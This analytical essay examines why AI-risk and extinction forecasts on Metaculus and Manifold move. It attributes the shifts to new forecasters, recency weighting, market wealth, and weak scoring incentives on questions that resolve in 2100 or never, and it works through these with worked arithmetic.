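# New forecasters and weak incentives as explanations for shifts in AI risk forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

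## How Metaculus and Manifold produce their AI risk numbers

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where members of the public estimate the chances of future events. Each site combines the estimates on a question into one running figure, the aggregate, and plots it on a public chart. Some questions concern human extinction and catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause. A rise in the aggregate may mean that well-informed people have become more worried, which is what people who write about AI tend to conclude when they cite these charts. The aggregate can also move because different people are answering, or because the people answering have little reason to give their real opinion on a question that nobody will settle before 2100.

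Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) calls the term, short for "probability of doom", "suddenly mainstream". Harford was writing shortly after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Individual estimates vary widely. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, contrasts the 25% chance of human extinction that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for the next few decades with the 2% that a group of experts gave for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Extinction is the more extreme event, so the disagreement is larger than the difference between these figures. When individuals disagree by a factor of ten or more, a website's number depends heavily on whose forecasts it counts.

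### Questions and how they resolve

A forecasting question pairs a possible event with a written rule for deciding whether it happened. People can enter forecasts between its opening and closing dates. At some point the platform resolves the question by ruling on what happened, then awards scores or winnings. Metaculus warns that the resolution date on a question's page is often a guess. Forecasters give a single probability of yes on some questions, and spread probability over a range of possible answers on questions about a date or a quantity.

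The simplest long-horizon questions have a deadline of 2100. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, posted on Metaculus by the user jzima (2017), opened in November 2017 and stays open until 2 January 2100. It covers extinction from any cause, and the aggregate forecast was 1% in October 2025. Manifold has a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party listing, showed it at 14% with 814 traders in mid-2026.

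Other questions assume that the disaster happens. Metaculus's *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) is about when the last human would die. It closes in 2250 and should resolve in 2300. One reading gave a median date of March 2046, which assumes that AI causes extinction and is easy to misquote as a forecast that humanity will end that year. No forecaster can expect to receive a score on this question, because Metaculus normally annuls a conditional question if the condition fails, and if this condition holds, nobody will be alive to be scored.

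Two older Metaculus forecasts are also conditional, so neither is a probability of AI catastrophe. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), 384 forecasters gave a 30% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. On a follow-on question (2019), which assumes an AI catastrophe, forecasters gave a 45% chance that it would kill at least 95% of people. That question is due to resolve in June 2101. A few questions have nearer deadlines. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) counts from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in every area) and closes in 2036.

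Manifold's users write their own markets, which can produce odd results. One market, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, offers a range of dates plus "Never", which wins if the deaths have not happened by January 2100. Eight traders had put "Never" at 22%, which, read literally, means a 78% chance that a rogue AI will kill at least 1 million people this century.

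Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus. If they can't establish what happened, they resolve the question as Ambiguous, and if the wording breaks down, they annul it. In both cases nobody gets a score. Metaculus could not settle even the near-term, widely watched question of whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022, because it had no clear evidence that the required hundred soldiers had gone in. On Manifold, the person who wrote the market often resolves it. The creator of *If humanity survives to 2100* promises to poll experts that year on what level of AI risk would have been correct to assume in 2023. The first commenter reasonably asks what happens if the creator is dead by then.

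### Metaculus

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Joining is free. Each member has one standing forecast per question and can change, reaffirm or withdraw it until the question closes. The published aggregate, the Community Prediction, is a median of these forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. It excludes bots' forecasts by default. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction while a question is new so that early forecasts don't anchor later ones, but after that newcomers can see it before they forecast.

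By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. On a question that runs for 82 years, that takes more than eight years. Someone can enter 1% and never return to the site, and their forecast will still count toward the median for all that time, though with shrinking weight.

A forecaster's track record no longer affects the figure people quote, the Community Prediction. Metaculus used to compute another aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records, but it deprecated that aggregate in November 2024. The Community Prediction gives a new user's forecast the same weight as a veteran's if both were updated at the same time.

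Metaculus members compete for scores, places on leaderboards and yearly medals. They can win cash only in tournaments, where the most accurate entrants share a prize pool. Question series have no prize pool. It is debatable how much members value their scores. In Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he had never heard anyone mention their Metaculus score in conversation, even in circles where everybody knew and respected the site. Metaculus has since replaced that points system, but a better formula doesn't by itself make people outside the site care about the scores.

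### Manifold

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold, a prediction market, in December 2021. Users buy shares with mana, the site's play money, instead of entering a probability. A Yes share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 0.14 mana, someone who believes the true chance is 30% expects to gain 0.16 mana per share, and so buys. Buying Yes raises the price, and buying No lowers it. Trading stops when nobody sees a profit worth pursuing, and readers treat the price as a probability, so 0.14 mana means 14%.

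The price on a Manifold market is set by the most recent trade, not by averaging people's opinions. People who agree with the price have no reason to trade. Those who disagree move it more when they commit more mana, but those with better uses for their mana don't affect it at all, and there are many of them on distant questions.

Mana has had some connection to real money for part of its history. In early 2024 users could convert it into charitable donations, and *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* urged them to do so before Manifold devalued mana from 100 to 1,000 per dollar. In September 2024 Manifold introduced a second currency, sweepcash, on selected questions, and winners could withdraw it as cash prizes. Every question kept its mana market, as Manifold told users at the time, so the cash period did not interrupt the mana price series.

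Manifold ended its sweepcash experiment in March 2025. Stephen Grugett, its chief executive, told investors that American regulators had become more permissive, which favoured bigger real-money rivals such as Kalshi, and that fewer people than expected had used sweepcash. Grugett and his colleague Ian Phillips have since founded MNX, a separate real-money exchange for AI-related assets that has raised $6.4 million, according to Digital Today. Manifold still ran on play money in November 2026. Its page for *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* offered new accounts 1,000 mana and linked to MNX, where people could trade the same thing for real money. Metaculus also keeps to its old model in late 2026, with scores and medals for everyone and cash for tournament winners.

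### Who answers

Neither crowd is a sample of the public or of AI experts. Metaculus says its forecasters are often "inspired by altruistic causes", and its priority subjects include AI and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken extinction risks seriously. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from technologies such as AI. These connections indicate where many members heard about the site, but not what share of them hold any particular view.

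Contests also bring new people to Metaculus. In January 2025 it was advertising a $10,000 contest with questions chosen by Alexander and a $25,000 contest with the investment firm Bridgewater. The Bridgewater contest had just opened to entrants worldwide and had a separate leaderboard for undergraduates. The extinction question had 1,285 forecasters that month and about 1,800 by October. Some of the 500 or so newcomers may have come for the prizes and then forecast on this question too, but the public count doesn't show how many, if any, did.

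The fullest description of Manifold's users comes from Grugett's letter. He wrote that a "significant fraction" of active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Bridgewater, the trading firm Jane Street and similar places. He gave no percentages, and he was writing to investors, for whom accomplished users are a selling point. His plan to change who uses the site is more telling. Manifold would stop "casting a wider net that could dilute our user base", recruit from technology and finance, and try to become the leading site for AI forecasting. If the plan worked, prices on AI questions after March 2025 come from a somewhat different group of users than earlier prices. Staff of AI companies may know more about the subject than the average user, but may also have their own reasons to view it a certain way.

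Outsiders have found it easier to track the number of users on Manifold than on Metaculus. The critical essay *Manifold Markets isn't very good* noted that Manifold published its number of monthly active users and Metaculus did not.

### Three ways for the line to move

Suppose five people have forecast the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Their forecasts are 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and Dana made the 2% forecast. If we ignore the extra weight given to recent forecasts, the median is 2%. A month later, the chart shows 5%. Here are three possible explanations.

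| What happened | Forecasts afterwards (%) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Dana reads some new research and goes from 2% to 5% | 1, 1, 5, 5, 10 | 5% |
| Two newcomers join, at 10% and 15% | 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15 | 5% |
| Dana believed 5% all along, had entered 2% because a low number seemed better for the score, and stops bothering | 1, 1, 5, 5, 10 | 5% |

An aggregate forecast can move for three reasons. The first is revision, in which people who had already answered change their minds and update their forecasts. The second is a composition effect, in which the mix of people answering changes but existing forecasters keep their forecasts the same. The third is incentives, in which forecasters whose answers never quite matched their beliefs start entering what they believe.

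All three cases appear on the chart as the same step from 2% to 5%. A record of each person's forecasts would show the newcomers, but it would not distinguish the first case from the third, because Dana's entry rises from 2% to 5% in both.

The Community Prediction on Metaculus can change when forecasters join or leave, even if nobody revises a forecast. In the example Metaculus uses to explain its withdrawal rule, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%. The Community Prediction starts at 70% with only Alex and Bailey, falls to 60% when Cedar joins on the second day, and falls to 50% when Bailey leaves after the third.

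Weak incentives are a less obvious explanation. Metaculus annuls questions that could realistically resolve in only one direction, reasoning that savvy forecasters would learn to lean towards that answer. Extinction questions have much the same problem, since forecasters can be rewarded only if humanity survives. Someone replying on Metaculus's behalf at Astral Codex Ten said the site encourages people to give their true beliefs on such questions, but this encouragement doesn't reward them for doing so. On Manifold, a commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called many of these markets "mana-weighted polls", because holders of Yes shares could never enjoy their winnings.

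Incentives that stay weak can explain why a forecast is too low or why nobody corrects it, but they can't by themselves explain why it changes. Explaining a change also requires a new rule, a new exchange rate, or new forecasters whose views go uncorrected because correcting them brings little reward. Weak incentives and new forecasters will therefore often both be part of the explanation.

A rise in the forecast supports different claims depending on its cause. If the same people raised their estimates, something persuaded them, which is some evidence that the case for worry has become stronger. If newcomers raised the number, the rise is evidence about who has taken an interest in AI. The new figure might be a better estimate if the newcomers know more, but it would not show that any informed person had become more worried. If the old figure never reflected what forecasters believed, the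 difference between the old and new figures doesn't measure a change in belief.

The public page for a narrower Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, doesn't show why its forecast doubled. At one point the question had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If those figures are unweighted, the lower half of the group was at 1% or below and the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. At a later reading there were 76 forecasters and the aggregate was 2%. The original 44 may have become more worried, or the 32 newcomers may have leaned towards the higher estimates.

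A stable forecast is no safer to quote than one that shifts. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that a Metaculus median barely moved for over a year, and that this might be partly because few people had entered new predictions. A median can also stay steady when long-standing members grow more worried while less worried newcomers join, because the two changes cancel out.

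## How newcomers can move an aggregate when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 people put the risk of some catastrophe at 4% on average. Forty more people join, and the newcomers average 18%. The new average is (100 × 4 + 40 × 18) ÷ 140, or 8%. The average has doubled, although none of the original 100 changed their estimate.

### Splitting a change in the average

Real crowds are messier, because some of the original members leave and some of those who stay change their minds. A change in an average still splits exactly into revision, entry and exit:

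A₁ − A₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (j/n₁)(J − S₁) + (q/n₀)(S₀ − Q)

Here A₀ and A₁ are the average forecasts before and after, in crowds of n₀ and n₁ people. S₀ and S₁ are the same averages for the stayers, who are present both times. J is the average forecast of the j people who join, and Q is that of the q people who quit. S₁ − S₀ is revision. The J term is entry, which grows with the number of joiners and with the distance between their average forecast and the stayers'. The Q term is exit, which is positive when the people who leave were less worried than the people who stay.

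Suppose that 20 of the 100 quit, and that these 20 had averaged 6%. The 80 stayers had averaged 3.5%, and they lower their average to 3% after some reassuring news. The same 40 people join at 18%. Revision contributes −0.5 points, exit −0.5 and entry +5, so the average again rises from 4% to 8%. The chart looks the same as before, even though the stayers became less worried.

The arithmetic is exact, but the split between entry and revision needs careful interpretation. Someone who changes their mind after reading an alarming paper in March and opens an account in April counts as entry. Newcomers can also cause revision. Metaculus shows members the current aggregate, so if newcomers push it from 4% to 8%, some stayers may suspect that others have information they lack and raise their own forecasts. The entry figure also depends on the baseline. The formula compares joiners with the stayers'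 later average, which gives 5 points in the example. Comparing them with the whole crowd's earlier average gives 4.7 points, and neither figure is more correct.

### Why a median doesn't split

Metaculus publishes a median, and the formula above doesn't work for medians. The median of 100 forecasts lies between the 50th and 51st lowest. If 40 people join and all forecast higher than the original 100, the median moves to between the 70th and 71st lowest, which are both original forecasts. As long as the newcomers are above those two, the median is the same whether they forecast 18% or 98%.

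The table shows two invented crowds that each gain 40 people at 18%.

| Original 100 forecasts | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 75 at 1%, 25 at 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 1% |
| 60 at 1%, 20 at 7%, 20 at 10% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 7% |

Both crowds start with the same average and median, and the same newcomers join each. The median then stays the same in one crowd but ends up seven times higher in the other.

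The effects of revision and entry are harder to separate when both happen together. In the earlier crowd of 100, with 75 people at 1%, suppose that ten of those 75 move up to 13%. This alone leaves the median at 1%, because 65 of the 100 are still there. The 40 newcomers alone also leave it at 1%. If both changes happen, only 65 of 140 people are at 1%, and the median jumps to 13%. The whole 12-point rise is attributed to changed minds if we count the newcomers first, and to the newcomers if we count the revisions first. Averaging the two orders would give each cause six points, but that split is a convention and adds no information about the crowd.

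On real questions, the median and the mean can be far apart. On will_aldred's question about extinction within five years of artificial general intelligence, 70 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. If that mean is unweighted, ten newcomers at 50% would raise it to 17.8%. An unweighted median would move up five places in the ranked list of existing forecasts, and may well stay at 1%.

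A median filters out random and joke answers, which is a good reason to use one. *Metaculus and medians* accepts this but objects that a median also hides the extreme views of serious forecasters. It cites a 2022 question on monkeypox infections, where the Community Prediction was about 248,000 and the mean of the same aggregate forecast was about 1.7 million.

### How Metaculus weights recent forecasts

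The Community Prediction isn't a plain median either. Metaculus calculates it like this:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person.
2. Number the forecasts from the oldest, which is 1, to the newest, which is N.
3. Give the nth forecast a weight of e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
4. Line the forecasts up from the lowest probability to the highest and add their weights until the sum reaches half of the total. The forecast at that point is the Community Prediction.

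In 2024 Metaculus renamed the Community Prediction "recency_weighted" in its data feed, according to christian's *Updates to Metaculus API*.

The weights rise steeply from the oldest forecast to the newest. In the invented crowd of 100 that gains 40, the oldest forecast weighs 2.7, the 100th about 22,000 and the newest about 138,000. If none of the original members updates in the meantime, the newcomers hold 87% of the weight while making up 29% of the crowd. Thirteen newcomers would be enough to hold half the weight. The Community Prediction would be 18% for both crowds in the table, including the one whose plain median didn't move.

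For larger crowds it is easier to replace the sum with an integral. The integral of e^√x from 0 to m is close to 2(√m − 1)e^√m, so the oldest m forecasts out of N hold a share of about

(√m − 1)/(√N − 1) × e^(√m − √N)

This equals one half at m ≈ 1,743 when N = 1,800, roughly the number of forecasters on the extinction question in October 2025. The newest 57 forecasts, about 3% of the total, therefore hold half the weight. The newest 180 hold 89%, and the oldest 1,000 together hold about 0.0015%.

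When N is large, the number of forecasts that hold half the weight is close to 1.4 × √N, so a question with four times as many forecasters needs only about twice as many newcomers to hold half. Metaculus has a similar rule of thumb that about √N people need to predict or update before the Community Prediction changes substantially. For 1,800 forecasters that is 42 people, and by the formula 42 newcomers would hold about 40% of the weight. If they all forecast high, the aggregate would rise to what had been around the 83rd percentile.

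The 1% forecast on jzima's extinction question mostly reflects the few dozen people who forecast most recently, although the page shows "1.8k forecasters" beside it. Some of them may be veterans who came back to update, but a newcomer's forecast always starts with the most weight. *The State of Metaculus* (2025) reports that more than 17,000 people registered for the site's forecasting contest with Bridgewater in early 2025. If one in 300 of them had also answered the extinction question, they would have held about half of its weight until other people forecast after them.

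Because so few forecasts carry most of the weight, some movement is due to chance. If a crowd is split between people at 1% and people at 10%, the mix among the latest 57 will vary from month to month even when new and old members hold the same range of views. Metaculus wants the aggregate to respond to big changes in opinion and stay fairly insensitive to outliers. But the formula gives the same result whether 57 old members change their minds or 57 new members arrive already holding the same views.

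The weights also depend only on the order of the forecasts, not their dates. If nobody has forecast on a question for two years, the newest forecast still carries the most weight.

### Reaffirming and withdrawing

Members can make their forecast more recent without changing its value. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that resubmits a member's current forecast as a new prediction. If 57 people on the extinction question pressed it on the same day, their forecasts would carry half the weight, and the aggregate could move even though nobody had joined, left or changed their forecast.

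This makes small movements hard to interpret. Between October and November 2025, the median date for the last human's death, on the question that assumes an AI catastrophe, moved from February to July 2046. The page for jzima's question, which lists this one as similar, showed it with 71 forecasters both times. Somebody may have revised their forecast, or one person may have replaced another. But the newest forecast among 71 holds about 6% or 7% of the weight, so one person pressing the reaffirm button might have been enough to move the median.

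Newcomers add forecasts to the aggregate, while withdrawal removes them. Metaculus sends a reminder email before it withdraws a stale forecast, and members can change the default limit of 10% of the question's lifetime in their settings. The earlier part of the chart still includes forecasts that were later withdrawn.

On the extinction question, the default limit is 3,000 days. Someone who forecast on the opening day, 12 November 2017, and never came back would drop out of the aggregate on 29 January 2026. In early December 2026, the default limit removes only forecasts last updated before mid-September 2018. The question about the last human runs from 2022 to 2250, so its first forecasts will stand until about 2045, shortly before the crowd's median date for the last human's death. On will_aldred's question, which runs from 2024 to 2036, a forecast lasts about 14 months.

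Automatic withdrawal probably began after February 2025, when *The State of Metaculus* announced that members could withdraw their forecasts but didn't mention an automatic version. Metaculus doesn't specify in its FAQ whether the rule applies to forecasts that predate it. The listed number of forecasters on the extinction question fell from 1,800 in October 2025 to 1,700 in November, but the default rule can't be the reason, because no forecast on that question could have expired under it before the end of January 2026. Some members may have withdrawn by hand or chosen a shorter limit. Both counts are rounded, so the real drop may be tiny.

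For the extinction question, the start date hardly matters because the oldest forecasts carry almost no weight. But each withdrawal renumbers the remaining forecasts, and the smaller N makes the weights steeper. Removing old forecasts therefore makes the aggregate more sensitive to the most recent ones. If the oldest 1,000 of 1,800 forecasts expired, the newest 37 would hold half the weight instead of the newest 57.

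On questions with shorter lifetimes, automatic withdrawal can remove people whose forecasts still count toward the aggregate. If the rule covers older forecasts, anyone who answered will_aldred's question in 2024 and then lost interest should have dropped out by early 2026. If people who lose interest in the subject are also less worried about it than those who stay, their exit raises the aggregate.

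New bots shouldn't move the default aggregates, which exclude them. The exclusion presumably depends on the type of account, so a person who enters a chatbot's forecast from an ordinary account would still count as a person.

### Who counts, and for how much

Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts but otherwise counts every member's forecast equally. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a friend of its author who finds the site hard to take seriously because "you can't size your bets". The friend was confident that the cryptocurrency Tether wouldn't collapse in 2021 and thought the crowd's probability of a collapse was much too high. The friend could have bet heavily against a collapse in a market, but on Metaculus their forecast counted only as much as one from somebody who knew nothing about Tether.

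The old Metaculus Prediction gave some members more influence than others, and on catastrophe questions this made a large difference. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* used the Ragnarök series to calculate the chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. The result was 12.16% using the Community Prediction and 3.66% using the Metaculus Prediction, a difference of more than two thirds without anyone entering a new forecast. Unequal influence doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Metaculus Prediction also corrected members' forecasts for past over- or underconfidence.

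The same post listed the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.3%. Extinction is a more extreme outcome than a 95% fall, but 0.3% and 12.16% are still far apart for one website. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warned that Metaculus forecasts on related questions can be fairly inconsistent because different users answer each one. The commenter gave no figures, but was describing the same composition effect, here between two questions instead of two dates.

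### What a newcomer can do in a market

In a market, a newcomer's influence depends on how much they stake. A simple model shows how. Suppose that all traders follow the Kelly rule, which means betting so as to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. At a price p, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is b will want to hold w(b − p) / (p(1 − p)) Yes shares, where a negative number means No shares. The price settles when these holdings cancel out, so that the sum of w(b − p) over all traders is zero. Solving for p gives

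p = (sum of w × b) / (sum of w)

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. If the crowd of 100 have 10,000 mana each and an average belief of 4%, and the 40 newcomers believe 18% and have a new account's 1,000 mana each, the price rises from 4% to about 4.5%. The same newcomers raised the plain average to 8% and the Community Prediction to 18%.

So a large number of small newcomers can move a market's price only a little, but one rich newcomer can move it much further. A newcomer with a million mana and the same belief of 18% would take the price from 4% to 11%, and the page would show only one extra trader. The number of traders on a Manifold market is therefore a poor guide to how far its composition has changed. The model also assumes that people are willing to bet on the question, but many traders avoid tying up mana for decades.

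In the model, the original traders bet against the newcomers, but this only partly reverses the newcomers' effect, and the price settles at 4.5%. It would return to 4% only if somebody had unlimited funds, or if the newcomers took the old price as evidence and changed their own beliefs. New traders therefore affect the price in the model, despite the argument that they shouldn't matter because better-informed traders can profit by pushing it back towards the truth.

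A thousand mana from a new account moves the price as far as a thousand mana from a veteran, whether or not the two traders are equally well informed. Over time, good traders should gain mana and bad ones should lose it, which would give veterans more influence because they had forecast well. But this process depends on questions resolving, and no market on extinction by 2100 has paid out yet. The large balances in such a market therefore come from bets on elections, sport, product launches and other topics, or from buying mana. Skill at those bets may carry over to forecasting extinction, but this hasn't been tested in the market.

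On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives extra weight to members with good track records, was barely more accurate than the Community Prediction. Their Brier scores were 0.107 and 0.108, where the Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. This fits the idea that proven and unproven forecasters are about equally informative as groups, at least on questions short enough to have resolved. It is only weak, indirect evidence for the claim about markets, because Metaculus isn't a market and because members' track records don't necessarily reflect how long they have been forecasting there. On the Ragnarök questions, the same two aggregates differed by a factor of three, and no resolution before 2100 will show which was closer.

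## What scoring rewards when a question resolves in 2100 or never

Metaculus has to wait until January 2100 to score a forecast of human extinction before 2100, and it can't score the forecast at all if humanity dies out before then. The site's scoring formula gives people a reason to enter what they believe only if they expect a score whichever way the question resolves and will care about that score when it comes.

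### How a proper score rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A simple rule would award the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 80% would score 0.8 if the answer was Yes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to show why this rule fails. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but someone who enters 17% will average 0.72 per roll, while someone who enters 5% will average 0.80. The rule therefore rewards forecasters for understating the chance of a six.

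Under a proper scoring rule, people get their best expected score by entering the probability they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) defines this formally, with R(y, x) as the score for a forecast of y when the outcome is x. The rule is strictly proper if, for anyone who believes the probability is p, the expected value of R(p, x) is higher than that of R(y, x) for every y other than p.

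Metaculus meets this condition by using logarithms. Its Baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero either way. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the best possible score is +99.9 and the worst is −897.

Suppose someone believes humanity has a 5% chance of going extinct before 2100. They could enter 5% or the lowest number the site allows.

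| Entry | Score if humanity survives | Score if humanity goes extinct | Expected score if both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +92.6 | −332.2 | +71.4 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −896.6 | +50.0 |

If Metaculus could score both outcomes, an honest forecast would score about 21 points more on average than the minimum forecast of 0.1%. But nobody will receive the scores in the extinction column. Without extinction, the honest forecast scores 92.6 and the minimum scores 99.9, so the best entry is 0.1%, whatever the forecaster believes.

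The most worried forecasters have the most to gain from entering a probability lower than they believe. If humanity survives, entering 0.1% instead of their real estimate gains 1.3 points for someone who believes 1%, 7.3 points for someone who believes 5%, and 32 points for someone who believes 20%. The site's other main score, the Peer score, compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It has the same flaw, since a forecast of 0.1% scores five points higher than a forecast of 5% if humanity survives.

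Proper scoring usually also assumes that people care only about their average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule can be proper for people who are indifferent to risk and still fail for people who dislike it. A cautious forecaster might enter more than 5% to avoid risking a score as low as −332. This could raise forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors, but not of extinction, because nobody would be left to receive a bad score.

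### Averaging over a question's lifetime

Metaculus scores each forecast for as long as it stands, then averages over the question's whole lifetime, counting any time without a forecast as zero. A year is about 1/82 of the extinction question's lifetime. If that question resolves No, someone who believes 5% but forecasts 0.1% for a year would receive about 0.09 more points in 2100 than for forecasting 5%. Someone who forecasts once and never returns would, under the default withdrawal rule, receive a tenth of the full score, which is 10.0 points for a forecast of 0.1% and 9.3 for a forecast of 5%.

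If a question resolves early, forecasters score zero for the remaining time. Metaculus calls this truncation, and new users often find it unfair because it shrinks their reward for being right. In Metaculus's example of why the rule is necessary, Alex has a 20% chance of losing a job this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards.

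Suppose Metaculus averaged only over the time before resolution. If Alex lost the job in the first week, that week's forecast would make up the whole score. Entering 99% for that week would earn 68 points on average, compared with 36 for an honest forecast. With truncation, the first week always counts for 1/52 of the score, and the honest forecast earns more on average, 56 points compared with 48.

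Catastrophe questions work the same way, since they can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. Without truncation, the formula would reward forecasters for entering high probabilities early. Metaculus' *FAQ* therefore also rules out moving a closing date back after an event if the event's timing affected the answer, although forecasters often like such changes because they give them more points.

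Metaculus also calculates spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set moment. For jzima's extinction question, that moment was 13 November 2017, the day after the question opened, so nobody who has joined since can earn a spot score on it.

### What happens when the two outcomes pay differently

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q. A point is worth a to them if the event happens and b if it doesn't, after allowing for delay and for the chance that no score ever arrives. With a logarithmic score, their best entry is

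p = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Only the ratio of a to b matters. The table shows the best entry for someone who believes 5%.

| How scores are paid | a : b | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes pay, on time or equally late | 1 : 1 | 5% |
| Yes pays much sooner, so a point is worth ten times as much | 10 : 1 | 34% |
| Half of the Yes cases end without a score | 1 : 2 | 2.6% |
| Only No pays | 0 : 1 | 0.1% |
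| Neither pays | 0 : 0 | Anything |

### Scores that come too late

A delay that affects both outcomes equally doesn't itself bias forecasts, but it gives people less reason to spend time working out what they believe and allows other motives to influence their answers.

Scoring theory usually assumes that experts care only about their score, as Boutilier (2011) notes in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. He shows that how far they will misreport for other reasons depends partly on how sharply their expected score falls as their forecast moves away from what they believe. On Metaculus it falls slowly. Someone who believes 5% and enters 10%, perhaps to draw attention to AI risk, would lose only 2.4 expected points even if both outcomes were scored. Someone who enters 2.5% to look level-headed would lose 1.4. These motives shift forecasts in opposite directions, so their effect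 on the aggregate depends on who is answering.

Metaculus offers some earlier rewards on long questions, but not for accuracy. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, each question counts towards accuracy medals in only one period, the shortest that contains its opening and scheduled closing dates. For the extinction question, that period can't end before the last day of 2099. Medals for comments and for writing questions are annual, so a popular comment on the extinction question can help the commenter win one this year. The question can also help its writer win a medal this year, because question writers get credit for every year in which people forecast on their questions.

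If one outcome would earn points sooner than the other, impatience biases forecasts towards it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, give an example from the forecasting site CSET-Foretell, where a user in the top 1% was forecasting whether the American government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The user wrote that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while the question could resolve No only years later, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

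The same impatience could raise forecasts of catastrophes that fall short of extinction. In October 2025, Metaculus had a 33% forecast that the world's population would drop by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If that happened in 2035, the question could resolve Yes and surviving forecasters could receive their scores then, but it can't resolve No until 2100. Impatient forecasters therefore have some reason to forecast high on this question and low on extinction, which stood at 1%. Most of the gap surely exists because a 10% drop is far more likely than extinction, but the incentives widen it.

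Truncation can't fix this, because it changes how Metaculus averages scores, not how much people discount the future. The medal rules help more, because a question that resolves early stays in its original medal period, so optimists get no early credit towards a medal. But a forecaster who just likes seeing a good score on the page would still get one in 2035.

### Scores for only one outcome

Forecasters on extinction questions can receive a score only if humanity survives, so they always have an incentive to lower their probability of extinction. Manifold traders normally can't collect after extinction either, but a commenter on Manifold pointed out that if all humans had been uploaded to computers, a market on the extinction of biological humans would resolve Yes and the uploads could claim their winnings.

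Questions that could realistically resolve only Yes would have the opposite problem, because the best forecast would be 99.9%, but Metaculus annuls them. It has left the extinction question open. That question's wording allows for both answers, but nobody would be left to receive a score if it resolved Yes.

### Questions without a workable answer

Metaculus says writing a good question gets harder the further away its resolution date is. Over 80 years, a data source may disappear or a definition may stop making sense, and the question may then be annulled or resolved as ambiguous. If this is equally likely whether or not the event happens, the risk doesn't bias forecasts. It lowers the expected reward, as would a delay that is the same for both outcomes.

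Questions about AI may be more likely to go unscored when the true answer is Yes. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster killing a million people, and a 50% chance that, if it did, administrators couldn't establish AI's role and would have to resolve the question as Ambiguous. The forecast with the best expected score is then about 5%, because only 5 of every 95 scored cases would resolve Yes.

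If no outcome can bring a score, no forecast can earn more points than another. The clearest case is Metaculus's question about when the last human would die if AI causes extinction. The middle half of its aggregate forecast ran from 2033 to 2086. The forecasters may have thought hard about these dates, but they would lose no points by entering 2200. A forecast can be sincere, a joke or a statement about how urgent AI safety is, and the scoring gives no reason to expect one of these more than another.

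### Does anyone enter a low number for the points?

A commenter on the extinction question described the strategy of entering the lowest possible probability, since the forecaster collects the points if humanity survives and nobody will be interested in the result if it doesn't. The commenter called this a half-joke. One reader quoted it in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the Ragnarök forecasts and argued that forecasters either take such comments quite seriously or are flippant about these questions for other reasons. The reader advised people to be extra careful before deferring to Metaculus on these questions.

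A reply pointed out that the strategy offers almost no reward, because by 2100 the user will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will be gone, or the user will no longer care about its points. Even slight concern for accuracy should outweigh that. Another reader roughly estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that the user still cares, which multiply to about 1 in 10,000. Somebody else objected that users' chance of survival should be higher than 1%, because it depends on the same big developments that effective altruists think about.

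For someone who believes the probability is 5%, the strategy gains 6.9 expected points before this discount and about 0.0007 after it. Even if the user were certain to be alive in 2100, the other two estimates would reduce the gain to about 0.06 points. The reply is right that nobody who does this calculation would lie to gain points.

But the points for an honest forecast are discounted just as heavily. Once the score is worth nothing, a slight concern for accuracy competes with other slight motives, such as enjoying a joke or feeling clever. Two very active Metaculus users discussed this elsewhere on the forum. One hoped that people who talked about betting low were joking. The other thought several were serious and cared more about feeling smart for having gamed the system, but neither user had counted how many people bet this way.

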